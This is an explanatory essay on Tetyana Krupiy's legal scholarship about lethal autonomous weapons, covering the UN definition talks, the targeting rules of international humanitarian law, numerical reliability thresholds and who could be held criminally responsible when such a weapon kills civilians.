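# Tetyana Krupiy on targeting law, autonomous weapons and automated decisions

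## Krupiy's career and the law her work starts from

Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy is a legal scholar who studies what happens to international law when machines take over decisions that people used to make. She is Lecturer in Digital Law, Policy & Society at Newcastle University in England, according to Newcastle Law School's *Staff Profile*. Earlier she was a postdoctoral fellow at McGill University in Montreal and then a researcher at Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands, with visiting stays at Emory University in Atlanta and at Oxford. Her author page on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, lists expertise in human rights law, international criminal law and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties may fight an armed conflict and whom they may harm.

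Her early work on artificial intelligence was about weapons. Her 2015 article in the Melbourne Journal of International Law, *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts*, is about whether a robot could apply the rules of targeting; it appears in the reading list that The LAWS & War Crimes Project (2019) compiled in Geneva. In 2018 she proposed a way to divide criminal responsibility among the people behind an autonomous weapon. By about 2019 she had turned to automated decisions about individuals. The profile from her visit to Atlanta, Emory University's *Tanya Krupiy*, describes how she approached them through vulnerability theory, the work of the Emory law professor Martha Fineman. Most of the titles from 2023 to 2025 in Newcastle University's *Browsing publications by Dr Tanya Krupiy* continue in that direction, with equality law prominent among them. She returned to warfare in 2024 with a post that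 considers AI as a tool for assessing attacks rather than as a weapon, and discusses whether it could help to evaluate how far military operations in Ukraine comply with IHL. The post opens with the strike of 23 January 2024, when Russia fired 41 missiles at Kyiv and Kharkiv.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Krupiy's 2015 article uses the older term "lethal autonomous robot". Diplomats have spent years working on a definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, a forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty through which states restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The draft definition in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and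 other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Identifying means recognising an object as being of a certain kind, selecting means choosing a particular one, and engaging means using force against it.

The draft clarifies that a system still counts as a LAWS if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. For example, a munition launched over a valley to hit any armoured vehicle it finds there is a LAWS, because software chooses the specific vehicle. A system also counts if its users employ it only to destroy equipment, which makes the word "lethal" somewhat misleading. Naval guns that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles seem to fit the wording as well, though the draft leaves room to exclude some types of system later.

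By the time the group settled its final wording in September 2026, the test was what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript of the closing day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. He also distinguished between cases where the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, and cases where they give the system a class of targets and let it identify which objects belong. The definition still covers a system working from a class.

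A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a person selects the targets. The crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, and the aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself, but a person watches the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Under the capability test, though, the same aircraft would seem to become a LAWS once it has a mode for finding and striking targets alone, for instance after losing its radio link.

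Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, in this case because a person must order the strike. Such a program might sift phone records and drone footage and give an analyst a ranked list of buildings. How much it differs from a LAWS in practice depends on what the analyst does with the list. An analyst who approves each entry after a few seconds formally makes the decision but may exercise little judgement. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it is called automation bias, and the December 2025 draft includes a recommendation that states reduce it as far as possible.

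### The rules of targeting

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest written version of the rules on choosing and attacking targets. Most states are parties, but some, including the United States and Turkey, are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the core of these rules is also customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. Some details remain unsettled. When Turkey agreed to join the September 2026 consensus, its delegation stated for the record that it did not accept the group's formulations as settled custom.

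These duties fall on people and institutions. The GGE on LAWS wrote in the draft that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Strictly speaking, a LAWS therefore cannot obey or break the law. The legal issue is whether the people who deploy it can meet their own obligations when the weapon does part of the work that used to require a soldier's perception and judgement.

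Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Article 48, with details in Articles 51 and 52). Applying it often requires judging what a person is doing and intends to do, as well as recognising uniforms. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, gains protection under Article 41 if he abstains from any hostile act. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. A patrol that sees a man on a roof at dusk holding something long, and cannot tell whether it is a rifle or a pipe, has to treat him as a civilian.

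It is less clear how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it read Article 50(1) as covering only "substantial doubt" that remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. A human soldier can work with that phrase, but an engineer who wants a machine to hold its fire in case of doubt has to turn it into a threshold, and the treaty doesn't specify one.

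Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander may not destroy a single parked fuel truck, for example, if the only way to do so is to bring down the occupied apartment block next to it. Harm and advantage are both judged by what could be expected before the attack, so a strike that kills nobody may still have been unlawful, and one that kills many civilians may have been lawful if nobody could reasonably have foreseen their presence. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. In the Galić case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed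 person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. Much of the later dispute about machines concerns this standard's reference to a person's judgement.

The rule on precautions in attack, in Article 57, requires people to take steps before and during an attack so that the other two rules have some effect. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. The duty continues after launch, so a pilot who sees a bus full of passengers drive onto the bridge she is about to bomb must suspend the attack if the harm to them would now be excessive.

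Suspending an attack is harder when nobody is watching, and diplomats have tried to apply these duties to LAWS in the December 2025 draft. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system may carry out by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the system in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. Most of these measures narrow the situations the weapon can encounter. They make it easier for a commander to foresee what it will do, but they do not supply the judgement that proportionality requires.

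### The mental element and command responsibility

A state may be responsible for an attack that violates the rules of targeting even if no individual has committed a crime. A war crime also requires a mental element, a particular state of mind about the act and its consequences. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the default is intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to bring about the consequence or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have read as close to virtual certainty. For a disproportionate attack, the Statute also requires that the harm be "clearly" excessive, a stricter wording than the Protocol's. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less demanding in Galić, where it held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians, knowing of the risk and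 taking it anyway, acts "wilfully" and can be guilty.

The gap between the two standards matters a good deal for autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer sends a LAWS to hunt tanks in a farming district, knowing that it occasionally mistakes a tractor for a tank, and it kills a family on a tractor. The weapon has no state of mind that a court could recognise as guilty. The officer did not want the family dead and was nowhere near certain that they would die. Convicting her therefore looks very difficult under the ICC's standard, but is at least arguable under the recklessness standard, depending on how large a risk she knew she was taking.

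Command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior who fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It appears in Article 86(2) of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A prosecutor has to show that a subordinate committed a crime and that the accused had effective control over that subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. The superior must also have known or had reason to know of the crime. For military commanders, the ICC's standard is that they "should have known" in the circumstances, which can cover a commander who negligently failed to find out. The superior must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to punish it or refer it for investigation. The Rome Statute also requires that the crime resulted from the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

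The doctrine was developed for human subordinates and is hard to apply to a machine. A LAWS cannot commit a crime, so there may be no underlying offence for the commander to answer for, and nobody can punish the machine afterwards. Peretko adds in *The Act of Killing* that if the weapon picks its own targets, the commander may not know that a criminal act is coming, and the principle would need modification before it could apply. Lawyers worry that civilians could therefore die unlawfully with nobody to hold liable, which they call an "accountability gap". McDougall (2019) examines the arguments that such a gap exists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*. Krupiy's 2018 proposal is one attempt to close the gap.

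### The UN talks at the end of 2026

No treaty specific to LAWS exists, so for now they remain subject to the general rules of IHL. The talks have not yet turned into negotiations on a binding treaty. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegation complained that a few states had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating new law in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). At the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*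 (2026) reported, and left open whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

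## Whether a robot could apply the rules of targeting

States wrote the rules of targeting for people to apply. In *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts* (2015), Krupiy therefore sets out to clarify which qualities a lethal autonomous robot would need to approximate human decision-making and apply the rules on a battlefield. She uses state practice to propose a numerical value for the certainty that the principle of distinction requires, identifies the reliability rate such a robot would need, and asks whether using three categories of robot would comply with the law.

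The meaning of "approximate" is important, because a machine might reach the same results as a soldier by quite different means, or it might need something like the soldier's own faculties. The difference hardly matters for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, because the gun doesn't have to work out what a missile intends. The US Navy's Phalanx, which Sari (2026) gives as the best-known example in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, has been detecting, tracking and firing at airborne threats by itself since 1980.

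A robot would have to do much more to comply with the treaty text on a village street. A man carrying a shovel towards a road may be about to mend a drain or bury a bomb, and the robot would have to tell which from his conduct. It would also need to measure its own uncertainty, because an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Proportionality would be even harder to assess. The value of destroying a target depends on the commander's wider plan, which the robot may have no information about, and there is no common unit for comparing that value with lives.

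How much of this a robot needs also depends on how much of the targeting it does. According to Sari, the working assumption is that autonomous weapons do not define their own targets. Operators write a target profile in advance, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon compares its sensor data with the profile. In NATO doctrine, selecting a target is a long process of narrowing down candidates. On this account, the weapon performs only some steps near the end, after people have supplied most of the judgement.

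Sari argues, however, that an operator cannot make every legal judgement before activating a weapon. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and identifying the particular person or object. An operator who activates a weapon against a class of vehicles does not yet have a particular vehicle to verify, so part of the duty remains to be done after activation. So does the proportionality assessment, because it presupposes a verified military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Sari reads it, holds that the operator must discharge the duty in full before launch. On that view the robot would not have to make any legal judgement, but it would seem to be usable only where the operator can be sure beforehand about everything that fits the target profile. If Sari is right, Krupiy's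 question about the robot's qualities applies to the whole period between activation and impact.

### Turning doubt into a number

Because the treaty doesn't say how much doubt should stop an attack, Krupiy looks for the answer in state practice, meaning what states do in war and what they say about it in manuals, declarations and official statements. That way, the standard comes from the states bound by it rather than from a programmer. But states tend to express it in words rather than numbers. One lawyer could read the United Kingdom's "substantial doubt" as a one-in-three chance that the person is a civilian, another as one in ten, and neither would be obviously wrong. State practice also includes mistakes and crimes, so anyone who derives a number from it must first decide which strikes reflect the standard and which breach it.

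Still, software that fires at some people and not at others has a threshold somewhere, and if lawyers refuse to set a number, an engineer will.

Krupiy proposes one figure for certainty and another for reliability. Certainty is how likely it is that a particular person is a fighter, while reliability is how often the machine is right across many people. A machine that is right 95% of the time does not necessarily give its user 95% certainty about each target.

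A hypothetical example, not Krupiy's own, shows why. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. A classifier, software that sorts what the sensors record into categories, correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. On average, it flags as fighters 47.5 of the 50 fighters and 5% of the 950 civilians, which is also 47.5 people. A flagged person is therefore a fighter only half the time, and an attacker who knows no more than that is plainly in doubt.

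The same classifier gives very different results in other crowds:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged, on average | Civilians flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | about 9% |

The calculation is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = (fighters ÷ civilians) × (share of fighters flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged)

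In the town this is (50 ÷ 950) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 1/19 × 19, which gives even odds. If the law required 95% certainty, again purely for illustration, the odds would have to be 19 to 1. A classifier that still caught 95% of the fighters could then flag only 2.5 of the 950 civilians, about one in 380 instead of one in 20. In a crowd where half the people are fighters, the original classifier would meet the standard.

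A certainty threshold does not by itself determine how reliable a robot must be, because the required rate also depends on what share of the people it will encounter are fighters. Commanders often do not know this share, and it can change within an hour, for instance when a market opens. A state that certified a robot at one fixed rate would in effect be certifying it only for some places and times.

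Setting the threshold on the machine's confidence score does not avoid the problem. If engineers trained the classifier on pictures in which half the people were fighters, its scores will reflect that proportion. In the town, only about half the people it scored as 95% likely to be fighters would be fighters, unless somebody had corrected the scores for local conditions.

A second check may help. If it were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, certainty about a person flagged both times would rise from 50% to 95%. But machine errors tend to repeat. A hoe that resembles a rifle in one image will probably resemble one in the next, so the second check has to be of a different kind, such as waiting to see what the person does with the hoe.

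*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The same criticism applies to anyone who proposes a required rate. A program that labelled everybody in the invented town a civilian would also be right 95% of the time, or about 950 people out of 1,000, but it would never attack anyone. A useful standard would need separate limits on how often the machine may mistake a civilian for a fighter and how often it may miss a fighter, because only the first kind of error directly kills people whom the law protects.

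### Fixed algorithms, learning machines and emulated brains

Krupiy assesses robots that run on a fixed algorithm, robots with artificial intelligence that learn from battlefield scenarios, and robots that emulate a human brain. These robots differ in how predictable they are, which matters at least as much for the law as their intelligence.

A robot with a fixed algorithm applies the same procedure every time, so engineers can test it, and the results should hold in the field as long as conditions there resemble those of the test. It does poorly in situations that nobody foresaw. Some anti-tank weapons, for example, search for the sound or ground vibration of an armoured vehicle and may strike a bulldozer or a piece of farm machinery. A commander who knows this can still use one lawfully in a desert, but may be unable to use it where crops are being harvested.

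A robot that learns in the field could adapt when the enemy changes uniforms or hides its tanks differently. But learning changes the robot, so a reliability rate measured in tests in March may not describe how it performs in June. Learning also requires feedback, which is scarce in war. If nobody tells the robot that the man it killed was a farmer, it may record the strike as a success and repeat the error. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft would restrict this kind of robot by limiting machine learning in the field.

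Much of today's image-recognition software fits neither description neatly. Developers train a neural network on a large set of examples, then freeze it so that it no longer changes when deployed. Krupiy's category of learning robots, read literally, covers those that learn from experience of battlefield scenarios. A frozen network does not learn while it operates, so in that respect it belongs with the fixed algorithms. Its faults can be slow to appear, but the system that is tested is the same one that is used. However, its rule for telling a fighter from a civilian came from the examples rather than from a programmer, and engineers may be unable to say which features it relies on. If most of the fighters in the training pictures wore beards, the network may be using beards to identify fighters. It would then pass a test on similar pictures but mistake civilians for fighters in a town where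 most men have beards.

For legal purposes, a frozen network therefore seems closer to a fixed algorithm, but inspecting its code reveals little, so assessing it depends almost entirely on testing under realistic conditions. But if the manufacturer retrains the network every month on recordings from the front, the weapon does learn from the battlefield, though only after a delay in which people can test each new version. The important question is then whether they test it properly.

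A robot that emulated a human brain would come closest to meeting Krupiy's requirement, because it would approximate human judgement by copying what produces it. No such robot exists. The neural networks in current AI are named after the brain but do not reproduce one. A faithful copy might also have fear, anger and prejudice, and it would be unclear whether it was still equipment or had become one of the decision-makers for whom states wrote the rules.

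### Whether a weapon has to distinguish at all

Krupiy reasons that because the rules are for people, a robot that applies them would need human-like qualities. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, starts from the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that IHL imposes duties on belligerents, not their equipment. A rifle cannot tell one person from another, and nobody calls it unlawful for that reason. Distinction governs how people use weapons, so users must know what a weapon does badly and keep it away from places where that would matter. Wood is criticizing Human Rights Watch and scholars such as Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, but if he is right, the search for human-like qualities is largely irrelevant.

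He supports this by replacing judgements about minds with judgements about visible signs. In a war between regular armies, many attacks are on equipment, and recognising a tank or a radar is an object-recognition task. A surrendering soldier has to show his intention clearly, by raising his hands or showing a white flag, and Wood says some existing systems can already recognise such gestures. For the wounded, the legal test is what the attacker should have recognised from the information reasonably available. The pilot of a fast jet does not have to notice what an infantryman in the trench would see, and Wood applies the same reasoning to a drone with poor sensors.

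Civil wars are harder, because fighters may look like everyone else and civilians may carry guns for their own safety. Wood proposes that the robot hold fire until a person uses a weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target. He concedes that a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone may be taking a direct part in the fighting without any sign that a machine could detect, and says that a cautious system would treat such people as civilians. That would protect civilians at some military disadvantage to the attacker. The system would still have to interpret a person's use of a weapon, because a shopkeeper shooting at looters and a militiaman shooting at a patrol may look much the same from the air.

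Wood's central example is an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but between five and ten are civilians, and a few dozen more civilians work in the office building next door. Wood stipulates that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

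One could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood replies that the drone cannot aim at anyone in the legal sense, because it is not an agent and only executes a process. Wood treats the attack as the act of the person who sent the drone, and that person directed the attack at the command centre.

This argument is persuasive about agency but less so about the target. A bomb can target nothing smaller than the building, whereas the drone selects people one at a time, and under Sari's analysis the duty to verify attaches to the actual person or object selected for engagement. If that is correct, somebody had a duty to do everything feasible to check that the cleaner was a soldier before the drone fired, even if a bomb would have killed her anyway. But a reading of the law that led the attacker to use the bomb instead would kill more civilians,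 which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. The dispute between Wood's position and Krupiy's depends largely on whether the law treats the people a weapon selects as targets in their own right or as part of the harm expected from an attack on something else.

Wood's result also depends on the setting. The drone does well because most people in the building are soldiers, as in the top row of the table above. In the street outside, most of the people it flagged might be civilians. Wood would accept this, since he holds that context determines which uses are lawful. He says much the same about unpredictable systems, which he judges by whether they are predictable enough for the particular mission. But the attacker in his example knows in advance roughly how many people the drone will shoot by mistake. In a real operation, a commander would need error rates of the kind Krupiy wants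 and a good estimate of who is inside to know this, so Wood's approach requires the robot's user to have the numbers instead of the robot, but does not reduce the need for them.

Wood's argument seems stronger for weapons already in service. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), these mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also warns that militaries are loosening the constraints on where and against what they may use such weapons. The more they loosen them, the more closely the cases will resemble the village street, where Krupiy's question is difficult to avoid.

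### Which human the robot should match

If a robot has to approximate human decision-making, the standard it must meet depends on which human it is compared with. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who does not exist. He responds to the claims that only humans have morality, suffer, take risks or can kill with dignity, and to the claim that applying the law requires human understanding. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and they misread what they see. A machine judged against their actual record might pass while still making many mistakes.

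The law's benchmark is the reasonably well-informed attacker of the Galić case. This standard differs from both near-perfection and the average soldier's performance, and it does not become more lenient because many soldiers fall short of it. Heller's point therefore weakens the argument that a robot must be nearly perfect, but it does not show that matching the average soldier is enough. It also creates a problem for any figure drawn from state practice, since a figure based on how soldiers actually behave would build their failings into the standard.

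Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how well the weapons perform. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose them even if they would comply with IHL better than people do. Someone who takes that view could accept every figure in Krupiy's article and still reject the robot. Her framework covers whether using a robot would be lawful under the rules of targeting, so an argument that it would be wrong even if it were lawful needs a separate answer.

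### Using AI to evaluate attacks in Ukraine

Nine years later, Krupiy (2024) proposed a more modest use of AI. *What role artificial intelligence could play in evaluating the compliance of military operations* suggests that international lawyers and civil society groups could use it to help assess attacks that have already taken place. Her example is the air bombardment of Kyiv, and the legal issue is whether a commander launched an attack or series of attacks with the aim of spreading terror among civilians. Additional Protocol I prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread such terror.

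Purpose is hard to prove from outside because investigators rarely have the commander's orders. Krupiy proposes that AI could help them estimate how far an operation deviated from how a "reasonable" commander would have planned and conducted it. They could then use the result to press states to comply with the law. She insists that AI should supplement the traditional approach to evaluation, not replace it.

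Her longer article in Spanish, *Puede la tecnología de la inteligencia artificial ayudar a las organizaciones* (2024), extends the question to international organisations and state authorities. It cites concerns from Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force commander, and the scholar Jade McGlynn that Russia was using aerial bombing to terrorise the population. Ukrainian authorities were investigating more than 122,000 suspected war crimes at the time. With so many cases, software that only sorted the evidence and flagged strikes for investigators to examine could save a great deal of work. Its mistakes would also be easier to correct than a weapon's, if a person reviewed the cases it passed over as well as those it flagged.

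The comparison with a reasonable commander is more difficult. No large collection exists of attacks that everyone agrees were reasonable, and a model trained on past operations would learn what is usual in war rather than what is reasonable. Outsiders also lack much of what the attacker knew, including the intended target. A large deviation may suggest an aim to terrorise, but bad intelligence, inaccurate missiles or incompetence could also produce one.

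Even physical damage may not show what a commander meant to hit. Krupiy writes on EJIL: Talk! that air defences shot down 21 of the 41 missiles in the strike of 23 January 2024. Wreckage from an intercepted missile may land far from its intended target, so a model that inferred the target from the damage could attribute to the commander a choice he never made.

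## Who should answer for a crime triggered by an autonomous weapon

Krupiy's first article on criminal responsibility, *Unravelling Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Loyola University Chicago International Law Review, 2017), begins with an imagined malfunction. An operator remotely controls a robot as it searches for targets. The programmer designed the robot to switch to autonomous mode only with the operator's permission, but the code is so complex that the robot switches without that permission. It then misidentifies a civilian as a fighter and fires at him.

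It is hard to hold anyone criminally responsible in this case. The operator never authorised the switch and the programmer had tried to prevent it, so neither had the intent or knowledge that a war crime normally requires. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that international criminal law developed around people who can intend, know and control what they do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, links the accountability gap to people having little or no control over a weapon with some autonomy in targeting.

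Heller doubts that this gap is unique to autonomous weapons. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who launched it has committed no crime, and he thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they make such cases more common. Bo agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, but she doesn't think lawyers should accept this as inevitable, since armies can use the word "mistake" to cover failures of a whole system. Heller's comparison seems right for a one-off malfunction, but it is less convincing when an army knows a weapon's error rate and uses the weapon anyway.

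Other lawyers would rather hold the state responsible, which decided to acquire the weapon and can pay compensation. Krupiy wants both state responsibility and prosecutions. She argues that prosecutions would also deter officials from buying unreliable weapons and armed groups from building them.

### Why command responsibility does not fill the gap

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains why command responsibility doesn't work for crimes triggered by autonomous weapons, though it looks like a natural solution. The ICC looks for signs of effective control, such as the power to promote, discipline or remove members of a force. A commander can withdraw a LAWS or confine it to a certain area, but he can do that with any weapon.

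Lawyers disagree about what counts as a crime by a subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that the physical act is enough, so a commander could be liable when a LAWS attacks civilians, even though the weapon has no guilty mind. They compare the weapon to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, whose commander may still be liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the required state of mind. On her view, if the weapon's autonomy means that its human operator lacked a guilty mind, the operator's commander is not liable either.

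The responsibility gap is widest for the victims of a weapon's first unlawful attack, because afterwards both the operator and the commander are on notice. Spadaro says the commander may then have to withdraw the weapon from use until someone has reprogrammed it. A commander who lets a subordinate keep using it could be liable for the crimes that follow.

Krupiy had rejected the doctrine six years earlier, partly by comparing LAWS with soldiers. She uses a Swiss government scale of autonomy. At the low end, the machine ranks data for an operator to interpret, and she considers it similar to a conventional weapon. Further up, it carries out a mission without consulting anyone, which resembles a soldier pursuing a commander's goal. To show how a LAWS still differs from a soldier, she imagines reinforcements who come across a child in a well. Soldiers would weigh the delay to their mission against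 the child's life, while a LAWS might not recognise there was a decision to make.

Krupiy concludes that highly autonomous systems are neither ordinary weapons nor subordinates, and that states should create a new legal category for them by treaty. Spadaro insists that they are still weapons. The disagreement matters little for criminal liability, because on either view the machine is not a subordinate whose crimes a commander can answer for.

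### How power works inside an organisation

In the Loyola article, Krupiy also argues that command responsibility is designed for the wrong kind of authority. A commander gives orders and punishes disobedience, whereas a manufacturer's employees influence a weapon through its code, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Several teams or companies may share that work. Krupiy therefore draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought people exercise power through everyday relations and routines as well as commands. She applies his theory to corporations, rebel groups, terrorist cells and procurement officials.

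In an example that is not Krupiy's, a manager might reward programmers for meeting deadlines and never ask how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters. The manager's priorities may affect the finished weapon more than any written instruction, even though nobody ordered the team to neglect these errors.

Krupiy proposes different tests for different people:

- Leaders are responsible if they had a "substantial" or "significant" role in deciding to develop the LAWS and in designing the structures that made its development possible.
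- The head programmer is responsible if he or she had "control over the deliberative process of the collective" concerning the software, a test Krupiy takes from the legal scholar Cassandra Steer.
- Operators are liable if, by supervising the system, they had a "material" ability to notice that it was about to bring about a crime and to end the mission.

These tests can reach someone with no formal rank, which is useful for prosecuting members of a terrorist cell with no clear hierarchy. The test for operators also protects them fairly well, because an abort button is of little use to someone who gets no warning. The test for leaders seems more troubling because it describes what they did in the organisation but not what they knew about the weapon. A director could play a large part in developing a LAWS while believing, on good evidence, that it was safe.

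### Six people and two criteria

Krupiy (2018), in *Regulating a Game Changer*, develops this into what she calls a distributed approach. She first rules out holding the weapon itself responsible, because she thinks redefining moral agency to include LAWS would not promote the goals of international criminal law. In her earlier article, she describes those goals as including deterrence and showing that victims' rights matter. Prison would not deter a machine, and Spadaro similarly doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon would achieve any of the usual aims of punishment.

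Krupiy had also argued in 2017 that moral agents must be able to reflect on their beliefs and choose whether to hold them. One of her examples was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated other users and wrote on Twitter that Hitler did nothing wrong. That example is less convincing now because today's chatbots can explain what is wrong with such a statement. Her argument from the purposes of punishment has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well a machine can discuss ethics.

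Krupiy would hold six people accountable: a senior political leader, a senior defence official responsible for policy on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a weapon manufacturer, a weapon designer, a military commander and an operator. She would do so because the LAWS is in a "matrix of relations" with them, meaning that they and the weapon operate interdependently. The six are also in such a matrix with one another. For instance, the designer's choices limit what the operator can do, and the official's policy limits the commander's options.

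Command responsibility defines authority too narrowly for this purpose, Krupiy argues. Her criteria are whether the person "exercised authority in the circumstances" over:

1. the LAWS, whether directly or through someone else;
2. "the manner in which the LAWS was integrated with the operator".

The second criterion plausibly covers matters such as what the operator sees on the screen, how long she has to intervene and how many weapons she must supervise.

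The article's two published abstracts differ on how the criteria fit together. The version from the Georgetown Journal of International Law, which published the article, joins them with "and", so a person would have to meet both. Tilburg University's version has "or", so meeting either would be enough, and many more people could face trial. It also uses the word "include" to introduce the two criteria, which leaves room for others.

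### A bus mistaken for a troop carrier

Suppose an army sends a LAWS to destroy troop carriers on a road out of a besieged town. The weapon mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier and kills twenty passengers. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* uses a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks hits a bus full of civilians. The table applies Krupiy's criteria to further hypothetical facts.

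| Role | What the person did | Authority over the LAWS | Authority over its integration with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Had eight seconds to abort, but was watching another of her twelve weapons | Yes, directly | No |
| Commander | Chose the road and the day, and assigned twelve weapons to one operator | Yes, partly through the operator | Yes |
| Designer | Led the work on the recognition software and the alert screen | Yes, if decisions made before delivery count | Yes, on the same condition |
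| Manufacturer's chief executive | Cancelled the last tests of the recognition software to deliver on time | Yes, through the designer | Doubtful, because she left the screen to the designer |
| Senior defence official | Wrote the policy that lets one operator supervise up to twelve weapons | Arguable, through commanders who follow the policy | Yes |
| Senior political leader | Approved the use of the weapon in this war | Yes, through the chain of command | No |

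With "or", all six meet the test. With "and", the commander and the designer clearly still meet it, and the defence official may too. The political leader doesn't, and neither does the operator, who had no say in how others paired her with the machine. Since Krupiy names both among the people who should be accountable, "or" fits her list better. But "or" also makes the test very broad, because a single approval in a capital city could make a politician answerable for what happened to a bus he never heard of.

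Even with "or", the operator's responsibility is hard to settle. She had authority over the weapon in the sense that she could have stopped it, but under Krupiy's 2017 test she could argue that, with eight seconds and twelve screens, she had no material ability to notice the danger. As for the manufacturer, the ICC can try only natural persons, so a prosecutor there would have to charge an executive, not the company.

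A criminal case also depends on what the accused knew, not only on their authority. Suppose the designer's tests showed that the software mistakes three buses in every hundred for troop carriers, and that 150 buses of evacuees will use the road that day. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon will misidentify at least one bus is 1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 99%. Anyone who knew both figures would be almost certain that the weapon would attack civilians, which comes close to the ICC's default standard of knowledge. But the designer knows only the error rate, and the commander knows only about the evacuation. Together they have the knowledge required for a conviction, but a criminal court cannot simply combine what they know to convict either of them.

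The matrix of relations describes this situation well, but the two criteria do not resolve it because they concern authority, and neither abstract mentions what the accused must have known. If the ordinary mental element still applies, the test could identify six suspects without leading to a conviction.

### Punishment without personal fault

If the ordinary mental element does not apply, a court could convict people for a killing they had no reason to expect. Spadaro argues that stretching command responsibility in this way would make anyone in supposed control of a weapon liable as a superior, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. Krupiy's proposal does not stretch command responsibility, but the same objection would apply if authority alone were enough for guilt.

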